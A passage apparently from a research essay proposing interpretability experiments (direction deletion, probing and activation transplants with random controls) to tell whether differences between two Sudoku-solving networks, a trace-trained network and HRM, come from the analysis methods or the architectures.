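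The most direct way to test whether the methods or the networks are responsible is to use each method on the other network. In Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, researchers could delete all the unit directions for the digit 4. If the later layers depend on the unit code, they should then lack the information about which rows, columns and boxes contain a 4, and the network should start to repeat 4s while still placing the other digits correctly. Deleting the same number of random dimensions, as a control, should not have this effect.

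In HRM, researchers would first train probes on each cell's vector to detect facts such as whether the cell's column contains a 4. They could then take two puzzles that differ in this fact and copy only that component from the puzzle with the 4 into the other. The score for 4 should fall in the edited cell, while an equally large edit for another digit or in a random direction should leave it mostly unchanged. They would have to repeat the edit after every update, since HRM could otherwise restore the original value from the neighbouring cells.

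If deletion also had little effect on the trace-trained network, Rodrigues and Kang's result would be more informative about deletion than about HRM. If the transplant worked, HRM would have a usable record that their probes didn't target. The networks would differ in a more fundamental way if deletion disrupted the trace-trained network but a well-targeted transplant had no effect in HRM. Training both architectures on the same puzzles would then help show whether the difference comes from the architecture or from the solving steps.
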